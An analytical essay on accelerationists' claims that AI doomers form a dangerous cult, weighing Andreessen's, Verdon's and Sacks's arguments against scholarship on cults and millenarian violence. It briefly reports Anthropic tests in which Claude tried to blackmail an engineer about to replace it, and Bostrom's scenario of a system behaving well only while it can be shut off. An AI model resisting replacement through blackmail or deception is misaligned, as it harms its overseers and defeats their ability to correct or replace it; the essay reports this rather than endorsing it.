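# The accelerationist charge that AI doomers are a dangerous cult

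## Who is accusing whom, and of what

Since 2023, several prominent supporters of fast AI development have attacked the people who warn that AI could end humanity. They include Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Guillaume Verdon, an engineer who writes online as "Beff Jezos"; and David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump. Between them, the three have called those who give such warnings a cult, a source of mass anxiety and a paid influence campaign. The firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, in April 2026 strengthened a more serious accusation, that talk of extinction gets people hurt.

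### The fear, and who holds it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The best-known argument that AI poses one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) sets it out from a sceptic's point of view. In this argument, engineers build a system about as capable as a person. The system improves itself, each improvement speeds up the next, and before long it is better than people at every kind of thinking. If its goal differs from what people wanted, they can no longer correct it. In Bostrom's example, a machine built to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, humans included. Such a system might behave well while people could still switch it off. It would not need malice to cause harm, because more resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. Critics dispute every step,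 and some, according to Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, consider the whole prediction an indirect form of hype.

"Doomer" is a label, usually hostile, for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction. People in the industry often express this fear as "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The label covers people who put that probability at one in ten and people who put it close to certainty, and they often want quite different things.

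Researchers have held the view longest. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, backed by military force, because he thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence is more dangerous than even nuclear war. Andrew Critch, a former fellow of the institute, also speaks of "an extinction threat". But he and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that fair solutions to AI's present harms are a necessary step towards preventing the catastrophic ones. Many such researchers came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, or through the overlapping "rationalist" subculture, where Yudkowsky is a central figure. Effective altruism has supplied much of the money and many of the people for work on AI risk.

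The heads of the leading AI companies have said much the same in public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The statement gives no probability or date and proposes no policy, so a person could sign it and go on building the technology, as all three men did. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but his company later lobbied against a California bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI developers. The lab leaders' position had shifted by September 2026, when Amodei proposed a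 coordinated slowdown and Altman and Elon Musk backed him, as Riley reported in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026).

Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI hold demonstrations, and Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Few of these activists have the lab leaders' money or access, and many regard the labs as the problem. Some of the loudest calls for restraint come from outside the labs and activist groups. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wants the labs to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understand the risks better.

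Some people use "doomer" for anyone who predicts serious harm from AI, or who merely gets in an AI company's way. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, one young entrepreneur called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little part in the decision and the directors mainly feared Altman was escaping their oversight. Some people also apply the word to scholars who study discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs and who think the extinction debate is a distraction. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former rationalist, calls the quarrel between effective altruists and their opponents "a family dispute" that leaves out those scholars' questions.

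### The accusers and their stakes

In this dispute, an accelerationist is someone who wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible with few restrictions. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose online movement that Verdon helped start in 2022. Its name is a pun on effective altruism. A would-be ally told Dodds that he looked for its conferences, meetings and foundations and found none. Some of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Land and his circle, including "hyperstition", an idea that helps make itself true because people believe and repeat it. An optimist can therefore hope that talking about a good future will help bring it about, and can blame a pessimist for helping bring about a bad one.

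Researchers of extremism use "accelerationist" in a sense unrelated to AI, for people, many of them neo-Nazis, who commit or encourage violence to hasten the collapse of society and replace it with a new order. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used the term in this sense in his manifesto.

Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he is still a general partner. The firm manages more than $100 billion, a good deal of it in technology companies that stand to gain from AI. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million from him to the political committee Leading the Future, up to the end of March 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) describes the committee as the project of executives and investors who want rapid AI development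 and lighter regulation. His partner Ben Horowitz also gave $25 million, so the two men supplied about two-thirds of the $75.5 million that the committee had raised.

Verdon is a Canadian quantum computing engineer who began to outline e/acc under his pseudonym in the summer of 2022. *Forbes* revealed his identity in late 2023. He founded Extropic, a start-up that designs computer chips for AI. His commercial stake is far smaller than Andreessen's but more direct, since demand for such chips depends on how much AI the world builds.

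Sacks is a venture capitalist, an early PayPal executive and the co-founder of Craft Ventures. He was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, when he reached the 130-day legal limit for special government employees (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) still described him as leading it in September. According to Riley, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his second AI czar in October and the head of a new task force, which Sacks was to advise from outside government.

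Sacks's investments drew scrutiny while he was czar. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) found that he and his firm kept more than 400 holdings in technology companies with ties to AI, under waivers from the usual conflict-of-interest rules. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers". Sacks answered that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. The dispute came as Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Sacks had helped shape the order, and Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Google had lobbied for it.

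The accused also have money behind them, through a rival political network, Public First, that supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of Anthropic's money was spent on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against a single candidate in New York. OpenAI has leaders on both sides. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a large donor to Leading the Future, while its chief executive signed the extinction statement. Andreessen's own circle is also divided. John O'Farrell, a former general partner at his firm, wrote in an essay that some of his friends and former partners had led the industry in amassing a nine-figure sum to head off "a more serious and meaningful debate"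 over the rules for AI (quoted in Wilkins, *Andreessen Horowitz Partner Quit Firm*).

A charge of paid influence requires evidence that the money bought opinions people would not otherwise hold, not just that donors exist. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger long before any of these committees existed. Likewise, Andreessen's investments give him a reason to dislike regulation, but they do not show that he is wrong about the people he criticises.

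### Cults, millenarianism and violence

In common use, a cult is a closed group with extreme devotion and control over its members. Sociologists once used the word more neutrally, for a small group with novel religious ideas. It became an accusation after more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in 1978 at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. In *Definitions of Cult* (1993), the sociologist James Richardson urged his colleagues to stop using the word, and many scholars now write "new religious movement" instead. They object that "cult" sounds like a description but implies a judgement. A reader who accepts the word has already decided that the members are dupes, and has little reason to find out what they believe or how the group treats them.

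The more exact scholarly term for the beliefs themselves is millenarianism, the belief in a coming total transformation of the world, often through catastrophe. Thelot notes that some reference works reserve "millennialism" for versions in which the new age arrives peacefully. He finds the same sequence in most millenarian stories: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia. Warnings about AI fit this sequence, with mass unemployment as the trials, a rogue superintelligence as the threat, and the engineer who solves the problem of control as the saviour. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

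The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. One of Thelot's own examples of the moment of danger is an approaching asteroid, and astronomers track asteroids for sound reasons. A forecast can resemble an old story and still be right, so its reasons need checking either way. Parts of Thelot's sequence also describe AI's optimists, who believe in the flawed human body, the promise of release from it and a final age of abundance. Verdon himself has called e/acc a "meta-religion". A doomer who expects everyone to die, with no paradise to follow, fits the pattern poorly.

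Most groups that expect the end of the world never hurt anyone. They wait, recruit, revise the date or drift apart. The historian of religions Catherine Wessinger compared the exceptions in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000) and found that the violence came about in several ways. Outsiders attacked some groups they thought dangerous, such as the Branch Davidians at Waco in 1993. Other groups were fragile. Their leaders' promises were failing, members were leaving, and they turned to violence to save their goal. She puts Jonestown in this category, along with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Still others believed from the start that they had to overthrow the existing order by force.

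On Wessinger's account, a prediction of catastrophe is a weak predictor of violence, much weaker than isolation, a leader whom nobody can contradict, a sense of persecution, or a belief that the group must bring about the great change itself. She also warns that the label "cult" can dehumanise a group and help start the confrontation that its critics fear. Her cases were mostly communities with a leader and a boundary, so they are less useful for understanding a lone attacker who has read things on the internet. The relevant research for him is on radicalisation, which is how a person comes to accept or commit violence for a cause.

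### Three separate claims

The accusers and their allies tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence and could be true even if the other two were false.

The claim that the movement is a cult concerns how its members live and who has power over them. Good evidence for it would be testimony from former members, checked against other accounts, that leaders controlled their money, housing or friendships, punished dissent or made it hard to leave. Open quarrels over strategy and easy departures would be evidence against it. Odd or frightening beliefs are not evidence either way. Dodds reports that effective altruists cluster in group houses and hold their own social events, which is some evidence, but many graduate students do the same. A single household might be a cult, but the signatories of the 2023 statement, who include competitors who dislike each other, plainly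 are not.

The permission claim is that the movement's beliefs, taken seriously, permit violence. This is a claim about logic and ethics, so it could be true even if no believer ever acted on it. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone soon needs three further assumptions to conclude that they may attack an engineer: that the attack would reduce the danger, that no peaceful step would do as well, and that no moral rule forbids it regardless. Supporting the claim therefore requires texts in which influential figures accept those assumptions, or a demonstration that their ethics gives them no way to reject them. Yudkowsky's proposal shows that he accepts governments using force to uphold a ban. This falls short of permitting violence by private citizens, though critics may fairly ask what justifies the distinction. The reason for rejecting violence also matters. Someone who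 rejects it because it is "completely ineffectual", one of the reasons that Platformer gives, might have to reconsider if it began to work, unlike someone who holds that murder is wrong whatever the stakes.

The causal claim is that the movement's language causes violence. Testing it requires evidence about the attackers: what they read and when, what other grievances or illnesses they had, and whether they would probably have attacked someone anyway. An attacker's manifesto is useful but weak evidence, because people borrow a cause to dignify an act they already had in mind. The number of people who hear the warnings and do nothing violent matters just as much. One poll that Dodds cites found 75 per cent of Americans concerned about existential risk, so the fear alone is far from enough to make someone violent, although it could raise the odds for a few. The charge of mass anxiety is a milder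 version of this claim, in which the harm is distress, and testing it requires data on people's mental health before and after they met the idea. Sacks's remark to CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear is "becoming a panic" is an impression of such distress, without the data.

Even if talk of extinction were proven to have motivated an attacker, investigators would still have to establish whether it came from the activists or from the companies they oppose. Altman and his fellow chief executives have described AI as a mortal danger for a decade, to larger audiences than any protest group has, and Platformer argues that much of the public's alarm comes from them. A true warning can also provoke a violent person, so proof that the warnings led to violence would be a reason to speak carefully about the risk, but not evidence that the risk is imaginary.

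## Andreessen's 2023 essay and manifesto

Andreessen made the cult charge widely known on 6 June 2023 with *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that Fortune (2023) put at almost 7,000 words. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction a week earlier. Andreessen (2023) promised a patient AI tutor for every child, faster science and higher wages, and then asked why so many people were afraid. He considered five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepted only the last. He made the cult charge at the end of his answer to the first fear, and it depends heavily on the earlier steps in that argument.

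### Why he thinks the fear is empty

Andreessen thinks the fear that AI will cause human extinction rests on a category error, the mistake of treating something as having a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone asks what colour a number is. He argues that evolution prepared animals, but not computers, to fight for survival. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will not "come alive any more than your toaster will".

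Bostrom's argument, however, depends on whether a system acts as if it were pursuing an end and whether people can stop it, not on whether it is alive. A chess program will take its opponent's queen even though it has no desires. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, also noticed an inconsistency in how it describes AI, which is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" when Andreessen discusses the benefits but only code when he discusses the dangers.

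Andreessen next complains that nobody can test the fear. He asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was near, and says the usual reply is "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is partly right, because nobody can run extinction as an experiment, and a forecast with no date or warning signs can't be proved wrong. But researchers can test the earlier steps of the doomers' argument, such as whether a system deceives its overseers or resists replacement. Andreessen names no observation that would change his own mind.

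### Airstrikes and treaties

Andreessen then says that the believers want restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and that their position "is already calling for physical violence". One of his links is to an article Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* in March 2023 in response to an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of chips that train the most powerful AI systems, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and track all sales of those chips. Multinational agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreements built a cluster anyway, he wrote that other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable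 to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted states to threaten such countries with nuclear weapons. He had actually written that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, which is alarming but is not a proposal to launch or threaten a nuclear attack.

Andreessen leaves out the states and the agreement, so a reader who doesn't follow the link could easily imagine militants with explosives. He also attributes the proposal to believers in general. Jacobs, who finds Yudkowsky "pretty weird", objected that Yudkowsky is hardly a typical critic of AI.

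Still, "enforcing a treaty" understates what Yudkowsky proposed, because a country outside an agreement has not consented to it. When *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that they knew of no treaty that allowed force against a non-signatory unless that country had attacked first. The commenter thought Israel had been right to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor, but pointed out that international law had not permitted it.

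Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that supposed libertarians were quoting his call for law and treaty as a call for violence. He returned to the subject in April in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), which summarised a draft treaty that would gather specialised chips into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. He said it would be beneath his dignity to "pretend that this is not an invocation of force". But he argued that lawful force is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", which makes it different from an individual's outburst of violence.

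Andreessen relies on the same distinction. He wants criminals who use AI to be prosecuted under existing law, and prosecution is also backed by force. Yudkowsky calls for violence in the same sense as anyone who wants a law enforced, with the serious difference that enforcing the law he wants could start a war.

### Credit, pay or a cult

After dismissing the fear, Andreessen explains why he thinks people hold it. He suggests that some want credit, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." An engineer who warns that his work could end the world is also telling people how important it is. This may well describe a chief executive who signs a statement about extinction and keeps building, but it fits Geoffrey Hinton badly. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks,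 quit Google to speak freely about the danger, and Andreessen himself links to a news report of his departure.

Andreessen thinks others do it for money. Economists use "Baptists and Bootleggers" to describe an alliance between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. During Prohibition in the United States, devout Christians supported the ban on alcohol and smugglers grew rich from it. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the Bootleggers are AI chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win, and cites the 2010 banking reforms, after which the biggest American banks grew even bigger.

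This is his best argument, because it holds even if the danger is real. As he says, Baptists who are sincere and right can still end up serving a cartel. The argument is therefore relevant to how legislators should write the rules, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

Andreessen weakens his Bootlegger argument by extending the word "Bootlegger" to anyone who draws a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic". His links there include Stanford University, the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit's tax filings and a grant announcement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Jacobs followed the Stanford link and found researchers, already on the university's staff, who reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. He called Andreessen's description of them "a plain old lie".

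Andreessen says that the statements of people "paid to be doomers" should be "processed appropriately", but the same standard would also apply to him, because his firm invests in the start-ups that regulation would burden. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, puts the firm's and its founders' spending on the 2026 midterm elections at $115 million.

A desire for credit or money doesn't explain why people who don't build AI and gain nothing from warning about it believe it is dangerous. Andreessen explains their belief by saying they belong to a cult.

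### What he offers as evidence of a cult

Andreessen gives little support in the text for the word "cult". He says the cult is "obvious to everyone in the Bay Area" and recalls California's history of cults, from the self-improvement programme EST to the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. That history would count equally against venture capital, which developed in the same towns. He also says that AI risk has attracted industry experts and wealthy donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who went to prison for fraud. He mentions "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs" but doesn't describe any of the behaviours.

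His hyperlinks lead to a magazine article on Californian cults, Wikipedia's account of Jonestown, a *Fortune* report on Bankman-Fried's funding of AI safety research, an essay from the newsletter Ribbonfarm and a Twitter thread by the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan. When Andreessen remarks that cults' written material is often "creative and fascinating", he links to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The most relevant link is to a first-person post about life in and around Yudkowsky's institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking.

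Calling a group a cult requires testimony of that kind. But this testimony concerns two small organisations in Berkeley, and Andreessen applies the word to the whole field of "AI risk", which by his own account includes industry experts and rich donors with no obvious connection to either organisation. He neither quotes nor summarises the testimony.

He puts more effort into a comparison with millenarianism, copying out Wikipedia's definition and inserting his own words in square brackets to fit it to AI risk. Four months later, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) set out his own view of the future, and much of the same definition can be fitted to that view too.

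| Element of the definition | Andreessen's insertion for AI risk | Counterpart in his manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| A group or movement | "AI risk doomers" | "Techno-Optimists", with a list of "patron saints" |
| A coming transformation of society | The arrival of AI | An "intelligence takeoff" |
| Everything changes afterwards | Utopia, dystopia or the end of the world | Goods as cheap as pencils, and 50 billion people or more |
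| Only dramatic events can bring the change about | AI bans, airstrikes, nuclear strikes | Deliberate acceleration of technology |
| A new, purified world | AI bans | Descendants who "live in the stars" |
| A reward for believers | Recognition that they were right all along | "Becoming fully human" |

The manifesto does not fit the definition perfectly. Andreessen denies being a utopian, says that change happens only "on the margin", and predicts no catastrophe. But he also applies the definition loosely to AI risk. "Utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world" covers nearly every possible outcome, so the believers could hardly fail to match it. He counts the ban on AI as both the dramatic event and the purified world that follows it. And every forecaster hopes for recognition. A definition this broad cannot be used to distinguish a deluded movement from one that merely expects great change.

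Even if AI doomers fit the description of a cult perfectly, AI would be no less dangerous. Andreessen concedes a similar point when he writes that the existence of a moral panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about".

Andreessen needs a cult to explain the fear of AI only because he has already decided that the fear is baseless, and that position has become harder to maintain. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. On his firm's podcast in May 2026, Andreessen pointed to Anthropic's finding that this behaviour came from doomer literature in the training data. If he is right, the doomers bear some of the blame. But he has also accepted that a machine can pick up aims its makers never wanted, a possibility he had ruled out when he compared AI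 to a toaster.

The tests are better evidence than the lab leaders' 2026 calls for a slowdown, because Andreessen could dismiss the leaders as Bootleggers. A staged blackmail attempt is far less serious than extinction, and none of this makes extinction likely, but it does give a sober person reason to worry.

### A fuller case from another direction

Émile Torres, who is no ally of Andreessen's, has argued the cult charge in far more detail, but against effective altruism, which only partly overlaps with the world of AI risk. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and begins with Bankman-Fried. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, met Bankman-Fried in 2012 and persuaded him to earn as much as he could in order to give it away. According to Torres, MacAskill and others then spread a false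 story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, while he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse.

Torres accuses the leaders of the same hypocrisy. MacAskill told a television audience that he gave away half his income, but did not mention a budget of up to $10 million for promoting his book. The movement's umbrella organisation secretly bought a manor house in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million, and Torres says most members found out only because Torres tweeted about it. *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, a review in The New Atlantis, adds reports of sexual harassment in a group house, and its reviewer also found it hard to avoid the word "cult".

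This is much better evidence than Andreessen's, though a good deal of it concerns fraud and luxury, which are also common in organisations that nobody calls cults. The harassment and the secret purchase are closer to cult behaviour, because they concern how leaders and housemates treated members. But Torres's source for the purchase is a post on the movement's own forum asking why the organisation had bought the house, and members who question their leaders in public do not look much like the followers of Jim Jones.

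Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* responds to Torres's wider theory, which groups effective altruism with transhumanism, rationalism and several other ideologies under one acronym. It argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these ideas as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. This is a reason not to treat everyone who fears AI as part of one group, but it does not settle the complaints about money and secrecy.

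Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, objects instead to Torres's use of "secular religion" as if finding religion in a supposedly rational movement discredited it. In *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026), she replies that attempts to rescue dupes usually obscure more than they reveal, and that the phrase should prompt a closer look at what people hope for. Her examples of people with such hopes include Altman, Amodei and Andreessen.

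### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The manifesto of 16 October 2023 covers AI along with markets, energy, population, greatness and other subjects. The word "cult" does not appear in it. "Existential risk" appears once, first in a list of names for what Andreessen calls a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign". The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management", which puts people who fear human extinction in the same campaign as people who audit a company's suppliers.

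The manifesto is gentler than the June essay in one respect. Andreessen says that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and he invites his opponents to join him. But he also describes them as a family might describe a relative who had joined a cult, as people "captured" by those ideas, sick with resentment, and in need of help to escape a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

Andreessen is much harsher on those who would slow AI down. He argues that AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and wartime friendly fire, so any delay will mean more deaths. He calls deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He is right that people die when a cure is delayed, but "murder" normally implies an intention to kill, and his calculation counts only the lives that AI would save. Fortune (2023) asked about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end".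 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accused him of "fighting a strawman".

The passage is also relevant to the claim that doomer beliefs permit violence. If delaying AI is murder, a legislator who votes for a safety law shares in the killing. An unstable reader could then reason as critics expect a doomer to, and conclude that violence is justified because many lives are at stake and identifiable people are to blame. Andreessen does not draw that conclusion, and nobody should attribute it to him, or to people who think AI may kill everyone and campaign for a treaty.

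Several critics thought the manifesto read like scripture. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" and, in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), called the text an "apostolic credo". Van Geuns also hears a "creedal note". Andreessen lists "patron saints" in place of notes and citations, with Verdon's pseudonym at the top. Disconnect's *The Religion of Techno-Optimism* describes him in the words of the historian David Noble, who wrote in 1997 of a faith in salvation through technology and its "millenarian yearning for new beginnings".

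Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, went further and described the optimists and the doomers as two cults with a common origin in science fiction, whose quarrel crowds out practical questions about AI. His evidence against the optimists is mostly about their style and intellectual origins, as is Andreessen's against the doomers. Repeating "we believe" is a convention of manifestos, and it doesn't show whether anyone controls the people who agree.

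### The "inner party" and the "outer party"

Andreessen attacked AI doomers again on X in 2026, no later than 26 May. The writer and researcher Aella had announced Plz Don't Kill Us, an all-expenses-paid, month-long residency for people who wanted to make videos about the dangers of AI. According to Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Andreessen replied that the "inner party" of doomerism was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money" and the "outer party" was "young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives".

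The terms come from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which an Inner Party rules and an Outer Party carries out its orders. The division resembles Andreessen's earlier one between Bootleggers and Baptists, but now the activists make the money instead of the AI companies, and the sincere believers are victims. Although Andreessen does not use the word "cult" here, leaders who live off deceived followers are closer to its ordinary meaning than anything he described in 2023.

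The post contains no evidence for either half of the accusation. "Dark money" normally means political spending whose donors are hidden, and Andreessen named no donor, sum or organisation. The programme went ahead in July. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes nearly 60 content creators, many of them beginners, gathering at a converted hotel in Berkeley that serves as the rationalists' clubhouse. It reports that the organisers hoped to bring "fun and sex appeal" to the subject. The setting fits the phrase "Berkeley lifestyle", and someone did fund the programme. But showing that such people go on to ruin their lives would take evidence about their health, work and friendships over several years, and Andreessen made his claim before any of them had arrived.

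## Verdon on mass anxiety and Sacks on the "doomer cult"

Verdon and Sacks have both used the word "cult", but they object to different things. Verdon thinks pessimism about AI is itself harmful because it makes people miserable and helps bring about the disaster they fear. Sacks thinks rich donors paid for the pessimism because they want governments to control AI.

### Why e/acc treats pessimism as a harm

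Verdon starts from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the energy in a closed system spreads out until none of it can do useful work. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that speed this up, such as living things, which copy themselves and consume whatever energy they can find. As Dodds explains, e/acc turns this contested theory into a purpose for humanity, which is to use as much energy as possible and build the markets and machines that capture more of it. In a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Verdon described his side as "building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

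Verdon gave a fuller account in July 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He wants to maximise free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Physicists write it as F = U − TS, where U is the system's internal energy, T its temperature and S its entropy, a measure of disorder. He argues that anything that lasts has to keep capturing free energy and become more intelligent to cope with a more complicated world, so he counts growth in both energy use and intelligence as good.

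He measures a civilisation's progress on the Kardashev scale. In Carl Sagan's version, the rating is (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is the power the civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity scores about 0.7, and a civilisation that used the Sun's entire output would score about 2.

The weak step in Verdon's argument is going from physics to ethics. Even if England is right about what matter tends to do, it doesn't follow that people ought to help it along. A forest fire also uses up energy quickly. Verdon would answer that he values intelligence and persistence, not burning for its own sake, but he chose those values and did not derive them from physics. It is also unclear what he wants to persist. He told Hsu he was "at peace" with several futures, including one with machines that have no tie to humans. Critics have accused him of welcoming human extinction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and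 the Accelerationists*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, called that a smear, because Verdon has said he does not expect AI to kill everyone.

If growth is the highest good, anyone who persuades people to slow down does harm. Verdon adds an argument from hyperstition. Drawing on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, he says that a brain predicts the future and then steers towards its prediction, as a car goes where the driver looks. He concludes that people obsessed with AI doom are "actually more likely to make it happen".

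This can happen in several ways. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses may let one escape. Vivid descriptions of superhuman AI may persuade ambitious people to build it, and one of Verdon's interviewers recalled that Altman had given Yudkowsky some credit for this. Verdon said that the heads of the AI labs then used "this cult" to recruit very clever believers. Andreessen claimed that it can also happen through the doomer literature in Claude's training data.

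But in each of these cases someone acts, by running an experiment, founding a company or training a model. None of them supports Verdon's advice to worried people that doom becomes much less likely if they stop thinking about it. He contradicts that advice later in the same interview, when he imagines an Earth that chose to slow down. Its people persuade themselves that asteroids are not worth thinking about, and an asteroid wipes them out.

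He also accuses doomers of trying to "kill variance", meaning to reduce the range of things that people try. Most new companies fail, a few succeed enormously, and nobody can tell in advance which will. Hsu said a doomer might reply that we should keep as much variety as possible while making human extinction as unlikely as possible. Verdon said that this was impossible, because the great successes are extreme and unpredictable events too. That is a reasonable warning about over-regulating start-ups, whose rivals and investors carry on after one fails, but an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

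### Infiltration and centralised power

Verdon has long suspected a plot by effective altruists and doomers. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he posted that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) quotes the post. Verdon offered no evidence of a plan, and Dodds's source had given a different reason for the dismissal. Verdon then advised his readers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly", so he apparently accepted choosing directors for their ideology.

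By 2026 Verdon had a better argument. He and Hsu reasoned on Manifold that a ban on dangerous AI would have to cover the whole world, because any country left out could keep developing it. Someone would have to enforce it on "every person in a basement", and whoever did so would also control the most capable AI and could use it to manipulate the public. Verdon expects such a position to attract people who want power for its own sake, even if its founders were decent. He called Amodei "a good person" but thought dishonest people could take Anthropic from him.

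This argument is a serious objection to the kind of treaty Yudkowsky wants, but it applies less well to people who ask only for safety tests or liability laws, which do not need a world government. It does not depend on doomers being anxious, deluded or members of a cult, and Verdon agreed with Hsu that most of them mean well. Verdon's remedy is to spread powerful AI as widely as possible, through open-source models and a right to own computing power, which he compares to the right to bear arms. He trusts that good AI systems will defend people against bad ones. It is uncertain whether the defenders would win, and they might have to stop every attack if the weapon were an engineered disease.

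### "Mass anxiety"

Verdon made his best-known remark about anxiety in 2026, in response to the Plz Don't Kill Us residency for video-makers. According to Clarke, he called such programmes "UGC psyop factories", meaning they turn ordinary people's videos into propaganda. He said they would cause "mass anxiety that is more dangerous than the AI products themselves".

Researchers could test part of this by randomly assigning volunteers to watch either doomer videos or something else, and measuring their anxiety before, right after and some weeks later. Random assignment matters because anxious people may seek out frightening videos, which would make the videos look more harmful than they are.

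The comparison with AI products is much harder to test. It requires measuring distress and everything AI might do on the same scale, and whether AI might cause extinction is itself in dispute. If AI has even a modest chance of killing everyone, no plausible amount of anxiety could be worse, so Verdon's comparison holds only if the doomers are already wrong about that risk.

He gives no data for either part. On Manifold he joked that he asks worried people whether they have an anxiety disorder, and Hsu replied that most of them do. His only evidence is that he gets messages "all the time" from former doomers who were depressed and felt that his philosophy had saved them. There is no reason to doubt that some people were in real distress, but people who tried his philosophy and felt no better have little reason to write to him.

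Video-makers provide better support for his complaint. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a Berkeley event where Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said he had rescued a failing video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment by replacing "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video reached 10 million views. Spartz said stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Another speaker, Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die."

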